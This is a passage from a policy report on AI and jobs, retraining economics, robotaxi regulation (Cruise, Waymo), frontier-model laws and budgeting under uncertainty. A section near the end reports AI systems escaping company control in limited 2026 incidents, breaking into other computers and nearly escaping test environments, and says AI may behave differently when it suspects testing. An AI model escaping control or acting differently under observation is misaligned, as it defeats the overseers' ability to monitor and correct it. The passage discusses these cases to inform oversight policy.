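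Employment among older clerical workers has held up so far, but they could be in more trouble later. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, whose research Brookings discusses, assessed how well exposed workers could cope with losing their jobs, given their savings, age, skills and local job market. Most highly exposed workers were fairly well placed, but about 6.1 million were not, mostly women in clerical and administrative jobs. Supporting this group would cost far less than supporting everyone with exposed tasks.

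Call centres may be the first large test. Karpathy told Patel that he expects AI to do about 80% of the work there, while people do the rest and supervise several AIs each. Unless cheaper service brings in many more calls, a centre with 500 staff would need about 100 people to answer calls. He also expects some companies to cut too many staff and rehire them within a year or two, so early redundancies could exceed the number of jobs permanently lost.

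Governments could also collect better information about how AI is affecting jobs. Since 2025, New York State has asked employers whether automation contributed to large layoffs. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would make major companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. A count of layoffs would have missed most of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, so such reports would also need to cover jobs that companies decided not to fill.

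### When retraining pays

Retraining is a common answer when one occupation shrinks, but its value depends on how long the new job lasts. Suppose a course raises a worker's pay by g a year. Let r be the yearly discount rate, which makes later money count for less, and h the yearly chance that AI takes over the new job and ends the gain. The course is then worth

Value = g / (r + h)

The two rates add up because they both reduce the gains expected in later years. The following table assumes that the course costs $15,000 and raises pay by $5,000 a year, and that r is 5%:

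| Yearly chance that AI takes the new job | Average time until it does | Value of the course | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| 28% | 3.5 years | $15,000 | about zero |
| 40% | 2.5 years | $11,100 | −$3,900 |

The break-even point is g divided by the cost, minus r, or 33% − 5% = 28%. A course that costs twice as much would break even at about 12%.

Long courses are riskier because AI can take the job before the student finishes. A two-year course delays all the gains by two years, which multiplies their value by e^(−2(r + h)). The course would be worth about $41,000 at an h of 5%, but only $4,500 at 40%. It would break even at an h of about 17% instead of 28%, even before counting the wages the student gives up.

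The assumed order directly affects h, as in the case of a truck driver who retrains as a bookkeeper. If general AI is more than 20 years away, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect, an h of 5% or less is reasonable and the course is an excellent investment. If general AI arrives in about five years, which is close to the Metaculus forecast, and takes over bookkeeping at once, h is around 20%. A short course would then be worth $20,000, still more than it costs, but a two-year course would be worth only about $12,000. If employers adopted general AI slowly, h would be lower and both courses would be worth more.

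If a displaced bookkeeper retrains for physical work such as electrical repair, the new job is less likely to be automated, because robots are still poor at manual tasks. But America has fewer than a million electricians, and if a million office workers joined them, pay would fall for all of them. Retraining works best when a small group moves into a large job market, which is the situation when self-driving vehicles arrive before general AI.

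The sums also assume that the course raises pay at all. In a 2018 study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the economist Benjamin Hyman used differences in how leniently officials decided claims to estimate the programme's effect. He found that workers whose claims succeeded earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that time. Skills lost their value even without general AI, so an h of 5% may be too optimistic for many courses.

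### Wages when machines can do every task

General AI could also leave people with no well-paid job to train for. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models this possibility by treating all work as a set of tasks that differ in complexity. In the model, machines take over the simpler tasks as technology improves, and people concentrate on the harder ones.

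Wages depend on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, because no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Wages can also fall before then if automation advances faster than companies can build machines.

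A stripped-down version of the model shows why wages may first rise a long way. Suppose that every product needs all the tasks and that extra work on one task is a poor substitute for work missing from another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Let a be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. A machine and a worker are equally productive at any task both can do. As long as machines do all the tasks they can and people do the rest,

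Output = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L)

The wage is what one more worker would add to output:

Wage = ((1 − a) × Output / L)²

With 99 machines for every worker, the formulas give:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 4 | 3.9 | 99% |
| 80% | 22 | 19 | 86% |
| 90% | 55 | 30 | 55% |
| 95% | 86 | 19 | 22% |
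| 99% or more | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Wages rise at first because machines do their share of the work in abundance, so output is limited by the tasks that only people can do. Once 90% of tasks are automated, wages fall because too many people are competing for the few that remain. From 99% onwards, some people have to do the same tasks as machines, so a person earns no more than a machine costs for the same work. Output is then a hundred times its original level, but wages are back where they started.

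Patel similarly suggests that pay in a single occupation rises until AI has automated 99% of the job, because the last 1% limits how much work gets done, and then drops suddenly when a machine can do that too. In the simplified model, the turning point depends on the number of machines per worker. It comes at 90% automation with 99 machines per worker and at 99% with about 10,000.

Patel's claim also requires that the remaining workers be hard to replace. He contrasts someone who needs years of special training with the person who used to sit in the front seat of a Waymo, whom the company could easily replace. Karpathy doubted that the effect was visible in radiology, and the modest rise in radiologists' real pay is weak evidence for it, since a shortage of doctors would also raise pay.

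If the model is roughly right, wages are a poor warning sign. In the model, average pay rises nearly thirtyfold and soon afterwards loses most of that gain, so a government watching pay might conclude that workers were safe just before it fell. The share of output going to wages is a better signal, because it falls from 99% to 55% while wages are still rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise find that AI's apparent effect on young workers has shown up in hiring and not in basic pay.

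### Income from something other than wages

The last row of the table also shows why a tax system built on wages would fail. Wages there are only 1 unit out of an output of 100, so a 30% tax on them would raise 0.3 units. A 10% tax on income from the machines would raise 9.9 units. Income and payroll taxes now supply over four fifths of the American federal government's revenue, and most of that comes from pay. Some economists therefore want to move taxes gradually from labour to capital, meaning the machines, software and shares that produce income for their owners.

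A heavy tax on automation could hurt workers while people still do a good share of the tasks, and help them once people do almost none. The tax discourages companies from building machines, and in Korinek and Suh's model more machines keep wages high for longer. If the simplified example had 24 machines per worker instead of 99, the wage would peak at 9 instead of 30. Companies might also move their data centres to countries with lower taxes.

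A regular payment to everyone, such as Yang's, would replace lost wages most directly. It would cost $3.1 trillion a year, about three fifths of present federal revenue, which is a lot to spend while most adults still have jobs. The fully automated economy in the example produces enough to afford the same payment easily. The main objection is therefore to starting the payment now, although many people also value work for reasons other than pay.

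Shared ownership would give people part of the capital itself. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed a national fund financed by a yearly tax of 2.5% on the value of large American companies, paid in shares, and of privately held land. He estimated that the fund could pay every adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. Alaska's smaller, oil-based fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Such a fund helps only the citizens of countries that have valuable companies to tax, so a country that buys its AI from abroad could lose wages without gaining any of the profits.

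Politicians have begun to take up these ideas. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a staff report claiming that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The estimate is weak, because his staff produced it partly by asking ChatGPT which jobs it could replace. The report called for a tax on robots, a 32-hour week and a share of large companies for their workers. In July 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in calling on governments to prepare for AI's economic effects.

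Supporters of shared ownership have a reason to want it before wages fall. Workers can now strike or vote for a larger share of profits, and employers have to bargain because they need workers' labour. If machines could do every task, a strike would cost employers nothing, and people without capital would have only their votes to bargain with.

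## What the order means for safety regulation

Governments can regulate AI by letting a company sell a service within limits, watching for accidents and tightening the rules when something goes wrong. The United States regulates driverless cars roughly this way. Governments can also put duties on the developers of general models before those models have hurt anyone, as the European Union and California now do.

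David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Regulators will have much more evidence if narrow systems come first.

### From permit to recall

In 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise had a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars with nobody inside, and in August the state's utilities commission let it charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

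Since 2021 companies have had to report such crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Cruise left the dragging out of its early reports. Its staff also showed DMV officials a video that, according to the DMV, ended before the car moved off again. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software.

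Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection and had then failed to mention the dragging. Cruise later paid a federal penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000 over its reports. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

The DMV took only 22 days to act because it already had the power to withdraw a permit. But it relied on Cruise for the best evidence of what had happened. Mandatory reports are of little use if a company can leave out the worst part, so the penalties for incomplete reports matter as much as the duty to file them.

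Waymo's trouble with school buses has taken much longer to resolve. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after reports that Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped buses. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. In December Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 cars for a software update, which it said all of them had received by November.

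Most of the violations happened after that. In November 2026 NHTSA therefore opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, to find out whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has greatly improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, has a separate investigation (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

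Thirteen months after the first investigation, regulators still did not know whether the defect was gone, and Waymo had been carrying passengers throughout. Letting the service continue was probably better than suspending all of it, because Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do. Regulators could have considered a narrower limit, such as keeping the cars off school-bus routes at certain hours.

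### American law on driverless vehicles

Federal standards cover the vehicle in detail but include no test of how well the software drives. The brake standard, for example, sets how quickly a car must stop once the brakes are on. Whether the software brakes at the right moment is, in NHTSA's words, "an independent question", according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the standards, and NHTSA can investigate and press for a recall afterwards. In May 2026 it opened an investigation of Avride, based on crash reports and video, after the company's cars crashed in Texas while changing lanes or approaching obstacles.

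NHTSA now wants a national standard for how automated vehicles drive. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes the work as a response to road mishaps. Regulators should learn from products in this way, but the process is slow. The Department of Transportation published its first policy on automated vehicles in 2016. Fischer's *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (2026) reports that ten years later NHTSA was still drafting an advance notice, which asks for comments before the agency proposes a rule. The department's national strategy of September 2026 creates no binding duties.

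The department has moved faster to relax rules that assume a human driver. In July NHTSA allowed Zoox to put up to 2,500 robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals into paid service each year for two years. In June it had dropped a voluntary oversight programme proposed under President Biden. Companies had suggested few would join, and safety groups had said a voluntary programme was too weak.

Emergency services have had some of the worst problems with driverless cars. In a letter on July 8, NHTSA told developers that the cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) explains that the letter asked for solutions but set no standard. Representative Kevin Mullin then introduced a bill that would require companies to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and their cars to start avoiding an area within two minutes of an official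 notice.

Congress has not passed a general law on driverless vehicles. The House approved one in 2017, but the Senate never did. A new version, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated cars and would let companies remove manual controls. A separate highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers driverless lorries. It would require companies to report incidents and to keep a person aboard school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials. It would also let a federal agency override some state rules.

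A House committee approved the highway bill in May, but the full House had not voted on it by early December. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicts that Congress will extend the existing law and leave the bill to the next Congress in 2027. According to Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026), the Democrat likely to chair the committee says he will not start from scratch, but critics want him to drop the bill, which they say would allow a rapid rollout of untested vehicles.

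For now, states decide which autonomous vehicles may drive on their roads. Rules California adopted in April 2026 require a company to test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a service. Each stage requires 50,000 test miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Since July, police have been able to send a manufacturer a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

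The test mileage can catch a terrible driver but cannot show that a car is safe. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 in 50,000 miles. If crashes happen at random, the chance of having none is

e^(−0.19) ≈ 83%

for a car exactly as dangerous as a person. A car ten times as dangerous would still have a 15% chance of a clean record. Regulators therefore need the means to collect evidence from cars in service and act on it.

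### Regulating before the cars arrive

Britain passed its main law on self-driving vehicles, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, before it had any commercial driverless taxis. The Act requires the government to authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself. The safety principles used in that decision must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver.

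A company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a person who is only standing by to take over is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving. Companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information or give false information, which is close to what Cruise did. Government inspectors can also investigate incidents to find causes instead of assigning blame. In 2025 the government said it would allow pilot services from spring 2026 and bring in the full system in the second half of 2027.

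British lawmakers could be this precise because they knew what driving involves and could watch driverless cars in Phoenix and San Francisco. Some American governments are now in the same position. A bill in Washington, D.C., would allow driverless passenger services by 2028 and limit all companies combined to 800 vehicles. Charles Allen, who wrote the bill, wants to avoid a repeat of Uber and Lyft, which arrived before the city had rules for them, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026).

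Ohio has no driverless cars yet either. A bill there would require them to stop safely if their software fails and make companies carry $1 million of insurance. In News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations*, an injury lawyer objects that victims might have to prove a design flaw to win compensation. Lawmakers can argue over such details because they already know roughly what kinds of accident to expect.

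Self-driving cars spread from city to city, so most places can regulate them early and still use evidence from the cities that had them first. A general model can reach customers in every country on the day its developer releases it, which leaves regulators no chance to learn from its effects elsewhere first.

### Duties on developers of general models

A law on general models cannot wait for a particular kind of accident, so it needs another way to decide whom it covers. The EU and the American states use the amount of computing that went into training a model. A common estimate is

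Operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
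|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | More than 10^26 operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million a year | The same thresholds as California |
| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it from theft | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
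| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in Senate Bill 315.

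European fines are large enough to affect a company's decisions. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year could face a fine of $600 million in Europe but only $1 million for a single violation in California. The American laws mostly require companies to write down what they plan to do and report serious incidents to the state. Neither law requires a company to get a permit before it trains or releases a model, although California requires one to operate a taxi.

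The computing power used to train a model is a convenient trigger for regulation because a developer knows the figure in advance, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. If software keeps improving about threefold a year, as Erdil and Barnett estimated, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take only 10^25 about two years later. A new company could then reproduce it without coming under California's law. The laws allow for this, since California's technology department must review the definitions every year and the European Commission can change its threshold. But lowering a threshold would also bring in many models that are no longer remarkable.

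Federal law could replace some of the state rules. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Other bills would go further than the states have. Pistillo and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give cabinet secretaries emergency powers over AI. These powers would resemble the DMV's power to suspend a permit.

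### Europe's calendar

The EU's AI Act covers both general models and narrow uses of AI. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) calls this a horizontal approach because one law applies similar requirements to many kinds of AI. The alternative is to regulate each use separately, as Britain does with cars. Park prefers separate rules because a system that might crash and one that might discriminate need different safeguards. His argument is fair for narrow systems but harder to apply to a general model, which may do hundreds of jobs its developer never listed.

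Under the Act's original timetable, most of the rules for narrow uses would have taken effect in August 2026, along with the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general models. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for narrow uses. Duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring will now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts on August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission's powers over general models still started in August 2026. For at least 16 months, it will therefore be able to fine the developer of a general model for breaking the Act, while most duties on a company that uses a narrow program to reject job applicants will not yet apply.

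The EU delayed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards companies needed to follow were not ready, so this general-first calendar doesn't mean that it expects general AI to arrive first. Writing the standards was slow partly because the high-risk category includes so many different uses.

The Act counts AI safety components in vehicles as high-risk but leaves the requirements for them to the EU's existing vehicle law, so the postponement changes little for driverless cars. The EU adopted rules for approving fully automated driving systems in August 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and at first limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. A national authority must approve a system before a company can sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The EU therefore regulated driving first and general models next, and has left most other narrow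 uses until last.

### How much warning is worth

People who expect narrow systems first and a slow takeoff have a good reason to regulate in stages. Weak systems cause visible accidents, the public demands a response, and officials learn which reports they need and which fixes work. By the time a system could do enormous damage, the government has trained staff and laws that courts have tested. This reasoning follows from Christiano's view that slightly worse versions of a powerful system come first. If Yudkowsky is right that the dangerous system may have no comparable predecessor, regulators will get little or no practice.

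The value of a warning depends on how fast regulators learn compared with how fast AI improves. Suppose they need 18 months after an accident to develop and check a fix, which may be optimistic given the school buses. During the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano expects, they could complete two fixes and start a third. In Davidson's central estimate of an AI-driven acceleration, three years of progress happen in one year, before regulators could complete their first fix.

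AI is already improving quickly compared with the pace of safety investigations. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows more than ninefold in the 13 months that NHTSA has spent investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. A car that passes a stopped bus in November 2026 has much the same fault as one that did so a year earlier, but a rule written for a general model in response to last year's accident may apply to a system that nobody uses any more.

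Even a long warning may not lead to legislation. Driverless test cars have been on American roads for well over a decade, and Congress has still not passed a general law on them. Experience regulating cars may also not transfer to general AI, because an official who has learned to investigate a crash knows little about how to test a language model. But some methods should carry over, such as mandatory incident reports, penalties for hiding evidence and checks that a fix has worked.

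Regulating early also has drawbacks. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles per hour, or 2 in towns, and required at least three people to accompany each one, including one walking ahead with a red flag. Parliament did not free light vehicles from such rules until 1896. Although lawmakers in 1865 could not have known how safe motor cars would become, they could have given the law an expiry date.

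In 2016 some prominent people in AI thought any regulation would be premature. Demis Hassabis told the BBC that it was "much too early" to think about it. Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, replied that governments already had AI policies, including research funding, privacy laws and rules for driverless cars. They also argued that policy can matter most while a technology is still developing, and that it includes much more than restrictions. Governments can pay for research, write standards and hire people who understand the technology without knowing which system will arrive first.

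The DMV could act against Cruise within weeks because lawmakers had given it the power to suspend permits before anyone knew what the first serious failure would be. A government that expects general AI first could likewise create powers to inspect developers and stop dangerous systems, and wait to set detailed safety standards until it knows more. Officials might use such powers for political reasons, so lawmakers would need to specify what evidence officials must show and let companies appeal.

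### Normal technology or early limits

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the strongest case for relying on experience. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and over decades. New methods may appear quickly, but companies then have to build products from them, and people and organisations have to change how they work. The last step is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as it has been with cars. In this report's terms, they think most risk comes with the diffusion date, not the capability date, so there will be time to respond.

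They think the same process will expose badly behaved AI. A company wouldn't put a system in charge of something important unless the system had first proved reliable at smaller tasks, and one that misunderstood its instructions would fail at those tasks. They also point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records lost out to more careful ones. Cruise's collapse fits this well, though it happened only after a serious injury and action by a regulator.

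Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is resilience, society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever the source. Governments would support better computer security, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise among officials. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few licensed companies, because such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and because one flaw can cause trouble everywhere if everyone depends on a few models.

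Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued for earlier limits in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They want governments to be ready to license the most capable systems, restrict how much those systems can do on their own and halt development if necessary. Because the speed of progress is uncertain, they propose rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress slows. A government using such rules wouldn't have to guess the order of arrival, but it would need reliable tests of dangerous abilities, which are hard to build.

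Critics of the case for resilience reply that some harms leave no chance to recover. A city can survive a badly designed robotaxi and ban it the next day, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its parameters and people have copied them. A system that had escaped human control might also resist being switched off. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this loss of control very speculative. They also object that drastic measures against a speculative risk can make real risks worse, for example by concentrating power.

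In a series of incidents in 2026, the leading AI companies lost control of their systems in a limited way. Pistillo and colleagues note that all of these incidents began with systems the companies were using or testing internally, not with products released to customers. That weakens the argument that slow adoption will protect the public, because a system can do harm outside the company before anyone has adopted it. The companies recovered, and the harm was limited, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The incidents are therefore better evidence for regulating what happens inside laboratories than for banning powerful models.

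Rules that start when a company sells a product do not cover this stage. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. California's law goes a little further and requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone. Self-driving cars are regulated earlier because companies have to test them on public roads. California requires a permit to test one with a safety driver at the wheel, but it requires no equivalent permit to test a general model in a data centre.

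Pistillo and colleagues want developers to report how well they supervise the AI systems that do their research. One proposed test would plant flaws in the systems' work and count how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. Airport security already does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. Such tests give regulators evidence about supervision before an accident happens, although people and AI may both be more careful when they suspect they are being tested.

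Another proposed measure is how long staff take to deal with a warning. Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of AI activity a week. If an incident produced 5,000 warnings, reading them all at that rate would take about two years. Staff could work faster in an emergency but might still fall behind, as Waymo's staff did during the San Francisco power cut.

The two camps agree on some safety measures. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*. They all supported transparency and better monitoring by governments, and agreed that it would be dangerous for a company to secretly accelerate its AI research. They still disagree about how likely this is to happen, and so about how much a government should give up to prevent it.

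### Present harms and future ones

The dispute over timing overlaps with an older one about which harms deserve attention. Some researchers concentrate on problems that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and unsafe cars. Others are more concerned with general AI and superintelligence. Each group has sometimes accused the other of wasting attention and money.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that separating the two kinds of concern does harm. Current problems can grow into future ones, and laws and habits formed now will affect how governments treat stronger systems later. Work on making AI reliable and its decisions understandable also helps with both. The school-bus investigation supports their argument to some extent, since NHTSA had to work out how to check a software fix in a system that the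 manufacturer keeps changing, and any regulator of general models will have the same problem.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone find the labels "near-term" and "long-term" confusing because people use them to run together four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how long its effects last, how certain those effects are, and how severe they could be. A government could use existing face-recognition systems to suppress opposition for generations, and a future general AI might cause only a brief, minor problem. Someone who sorts risks only by whether the technology exists yet would misjudge both cases.

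If general AI comes first, its dangers are no longer "long-term" in the sense of being far away, but they may still be uncertain. Even a regulator who knows the date of arrival has to decide how much evidence to require before acting on a severe risk.

*Bridging the gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposes that people with different concerns about AI cooperate through what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorised agreement. In such an agreement, people support the same policy for different reasons without trying to settle their deeper dispute. For example, someone worried about biased hiring and someone worried about superintelligence could both support outside audits of AI companies.

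The bill in Washington, D.C., has a similar appeal. It combines safety rules for robotaxis with a right for rideshare drivers to organise and requirements to serve disabled passengers. A union official and a road-safety campaigner could both support it even if they disagree about whether the city needs driverless cars.

Such agreements are harder to reach when a policy has large drawbacks that only one side thinks are justified. Both groups can accept audits and incident reports because the burden is small. A legal limit on training larger models could delay useful medicines and software for years, and people who expect AI to spread slowly see little reason to accept that delay. Regulators also have limited staff, so they have to choose between inspecting a hiring program and inspecting a general model even when everyone agrees that both need inspection.

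## Setting priorities when the order is unknown

A government has to spend money and pass laws before anyone knows whether driverless vehicles or general AI will come first. Suppose it has a fixed budget and three plans to choose from. The single-occupation plan supports taxi and truck drivers and regulates the vehicles that replace them. The general plan prepares for a program that can do most remote work. The mixed plan splits the budget between the two. The payoffs below are invented, and measure how much good each plan does in arbitrary units:

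| Plan | Driving first | General AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Single-occupation | 10 | 2 |
| General | 4 | 20 |
| Mixed | 9 | 16 |

The mixed plan does nearly as well as the best plan in each column because the first money spent on a problem usually does the most good.

Let p be the probability that driving comes first. The expected payoffs are

Single-occupation = 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

General = 4p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 16p

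Mixed = 9p + 16(1 − p) = 16 − 7p

The single-occupation plan beats the general plan when 2 + 8p is more than 20 − 16p, which requires p to be above 0.75. An even chance isn't enough, because wrongly preparing only for driving loses 18 units (20 − 2), while wrongly preparing only for general AI loses 6 (10 − 4).

The mixed plan beats the general plan when p is above 4/9 (0.44) and the single-occupation plan when p is below 14/15 (0.93), so it is the best choice over about half the possible range of p. A forecaster who gives driving a 70% chance of coming first would expect 11.1 units from the mixed plan, 8.8 from the general plan and 7.6 from the single-occupation plan.

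Some economists doubt that anyone can estimate p usefully. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) studied four futures for the American economy in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* but declined to give any of them a probability, which they called "exceedingly difficult". A government that shares this doubt can instead compare the most it could lose by wrongly choosing each plan, which is 18 units for the single-occupation plan, 6 for the general plan and 4 for the mixed plan.

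The answer depends on the payoffs, though. Suppose full preparation for general AI is worth 40 units instead of 20, because an unprepared country would suffer much greater harm, and half-measures are worth no more than before. The general plan's expected payoff is then 40 − 36p, and the mixed plan's is higher only when p is above 0.83. Even a government that was 80% sure driving would come first should therefore prepare mainly for general AI.

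This is why people who fear a catastrophe want to prepare for general AI even if they think it will probably come second. It is also a weakness of the method, since a large enough invented payoff can justify almost any priority. If the 40 were 1,000, the general plan would be best unless the government was more than 99.4% sure that driving would come first.

### What the table leaves out

The table leaves out the time between the two arrivals. If general AI came two years after driverless cars became common, the country would need the general plan almost at once, and a payoff of 4 for having it ready would be far too low. If the gap were thirty years, the government could write a better plan later, and 4 might be too high.

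Some policies take years to become useful. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes investment accounts that would eventually cover every working-age American, funded partly with shares in AI companies. It argues that the accounts must start before any disruption is visible because they need time to grow. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $1,280 in five years and $2,650 in twenty. The accounts are meant for a world with general AI, but they would help most if it came late.

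Other policies lose value once general AI exists. Retraining does, because AI may take the new job before the course has paid for itself. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm if demand for human work falls permanently, because they tie people's income more closely to having a job. A tax credit for firms that keep their staff might have this drawback. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) concludes that if machines steadily reduce the value of labour, society should phase out work gradually, starting with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. The tax credit would pay firms to keep some of those people at work.

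A government can also make some preparations at low cost now and expand them later. Suppose building a system that could pay benefits to millions more people costs 1 unit, and having it ready is worth 6 units if general AI comes first. The system is then worth building if general AI has more than a one-in-six chance of coming first, even if the government never uses it otherwise. The three plans in the table treat preparation as a single decision, so they understate the value of small first steps.

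### Policies that help in either order

Better labour data would be useful whether narrow or general AI arrives first. According to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), economists don't agree on how AI has affected jobs so far, partly because its effects are hard to separate from everything else that affects the economy. Anthropic wants statistical agencies to measure how much workers use AI, and wants AI companies, including itself, to report on how customers use their products. It also proposes a small government unit that would follow AI from one industry to the next and warn of early signs of trouble. The unit could track drivers' pay city by city if automated driving came first, or how many beginners firms hire if general AI did.

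Incident reporting is also useful whichever kind of AI arrives first. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes a system for companies to report AI failures, misuse and near misses to the authorities. Near misses are much more common than accidents, so regulators can learn from them sooner. A self-driving car that brakes just in time for a school bus and a program that nearly escapes its test environment need different investigators, but in both cases someone outside the company must be able to read the logs.

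Regulators need their own engineers. They can't hire them quickly in a crisis, because engineers take time to train as investigators and AI companies want many of the same people. Engineers who start by checking robotaxi software could later help to test general models.

Income support is the largest policy that suits both orders. Unemployment insurance could support a few hundred thousand truck drivers or several million office workers, but the American system is in poor condition. Anthropic says that many states still run it on old computer systems that were overwhelmed during the pandemic, took months to start emergency payments and paid out billions of dollars in error. Replacing them would also help in an ordinary recession. Anthropic also cites research finding that longer benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work and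 helped families keep paying for essentials.

That spending protects other people's jobs. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that Anthropic's economic model calculates how much AI lets the country produce, but not whether people can afford to buy it. If millions of people lost their pay and had no support, shops and restaurants would lose customers and lay off staff as well.

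Whichever kind of AI arrives first, support works best if officials don't have to decide why someone lost a job. OpenAI has suggested temporary help for workers in particular industries. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects that this would repeat the narrow eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance. A truck driver might qualify, while a truck-stop cook who lost her job for the same reason would not.

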